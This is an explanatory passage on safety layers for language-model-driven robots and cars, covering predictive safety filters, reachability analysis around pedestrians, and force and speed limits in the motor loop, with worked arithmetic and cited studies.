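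A predictive safety filter allows an action only if it can also find a backup plan, several steps long, that ends in a safe state, such as standing still. If it can't find a new backup plan at the next step, it continues with the old one. Engineers therefore need to compute only a small safe set for the end of the plan, which is easier than finding the largest possible one.

Reachability analysis calculates everywhere that other people and vehicles could be, rather than predicting one path for each. A pedestrian who can walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres of their current position after 1.5 seconds. A plan that avoids this whole area is safe even if the pedestrian turns suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) use reachability analysis in SanDRA to check driving decisions made by a language model.

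The guarantee holds only if no one moves faster than the assumed maximum speed, and a runner or a cyclist would exceed the speed assumed above. The method can also be too cautious. The possible areas grow with time, so in a crowd they may soon cover every route and leave the robot standing still.

In highway simulations by Atsuta and colleagues, the car had no collisions even when GPT-4o's prompt contained no safety instructions. This is some evidence for checking a language model's decisions after it makes them. Their MPC software did more than a safety filter does, because it could adjust or reject whole manoeuvres. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues leave safety filters for future work.

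A filter doesn't fix a bad cost function. If the cost keeps pulling the robot towards the wall, the filter has to correct the robot at every step, and the robot may stay at 0.9 metres without finishing its task. Frequent corrections can warn of a bad cost, so engineers could record how often the filter intervenes and return to the previous cost when the number rises sharply.

### Limits in the motor loop

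The final place for a limit is the fast loop that controls the motors. In CoRAL, this loop runs a hundred times for every new plan, so a force limit there could act between plans. The limit would also work without a camera, a cost function or a prediction.

Each limit applies only to the quantity it is set on. Suppose a stretched-out arm has three joints, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 metres from its hand, and each may turn at up to 1 radian per second. If all three turn the same way at that speed, the hand moves at 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 metres per second. Every joint is within its limit, but the hand is moving fast for one near a person. The loop needs a separate limit on the speed of the hand, and perhaps another for the elbow.

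A lower speed greatly reduces the harm from a collision, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. If the moving part of the arm behaves like a 5-kilogram mass, it carries 8.1 joules at 1.8 metres per second and 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. However, every task takes longer at the lower speed, even when nobody is nearby.

Force limits can make a robot more capable as well as safer. GPT-6 Astra was less reliable at pivoting objects when Shan and colleagues removed the force limit and the arm's ability to give way. They removed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the force limit contributed.

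Cutting the power isn't always safe, since a two-legged robot that loses torque falls over and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. These machines need a planned way to stop, such as sitting down or pulling over. Motor limits also don't prevent every harmful action. A robot arm can push a glass off a table or pour hot water onto someone's hand while every force and speed stays well within its limit.
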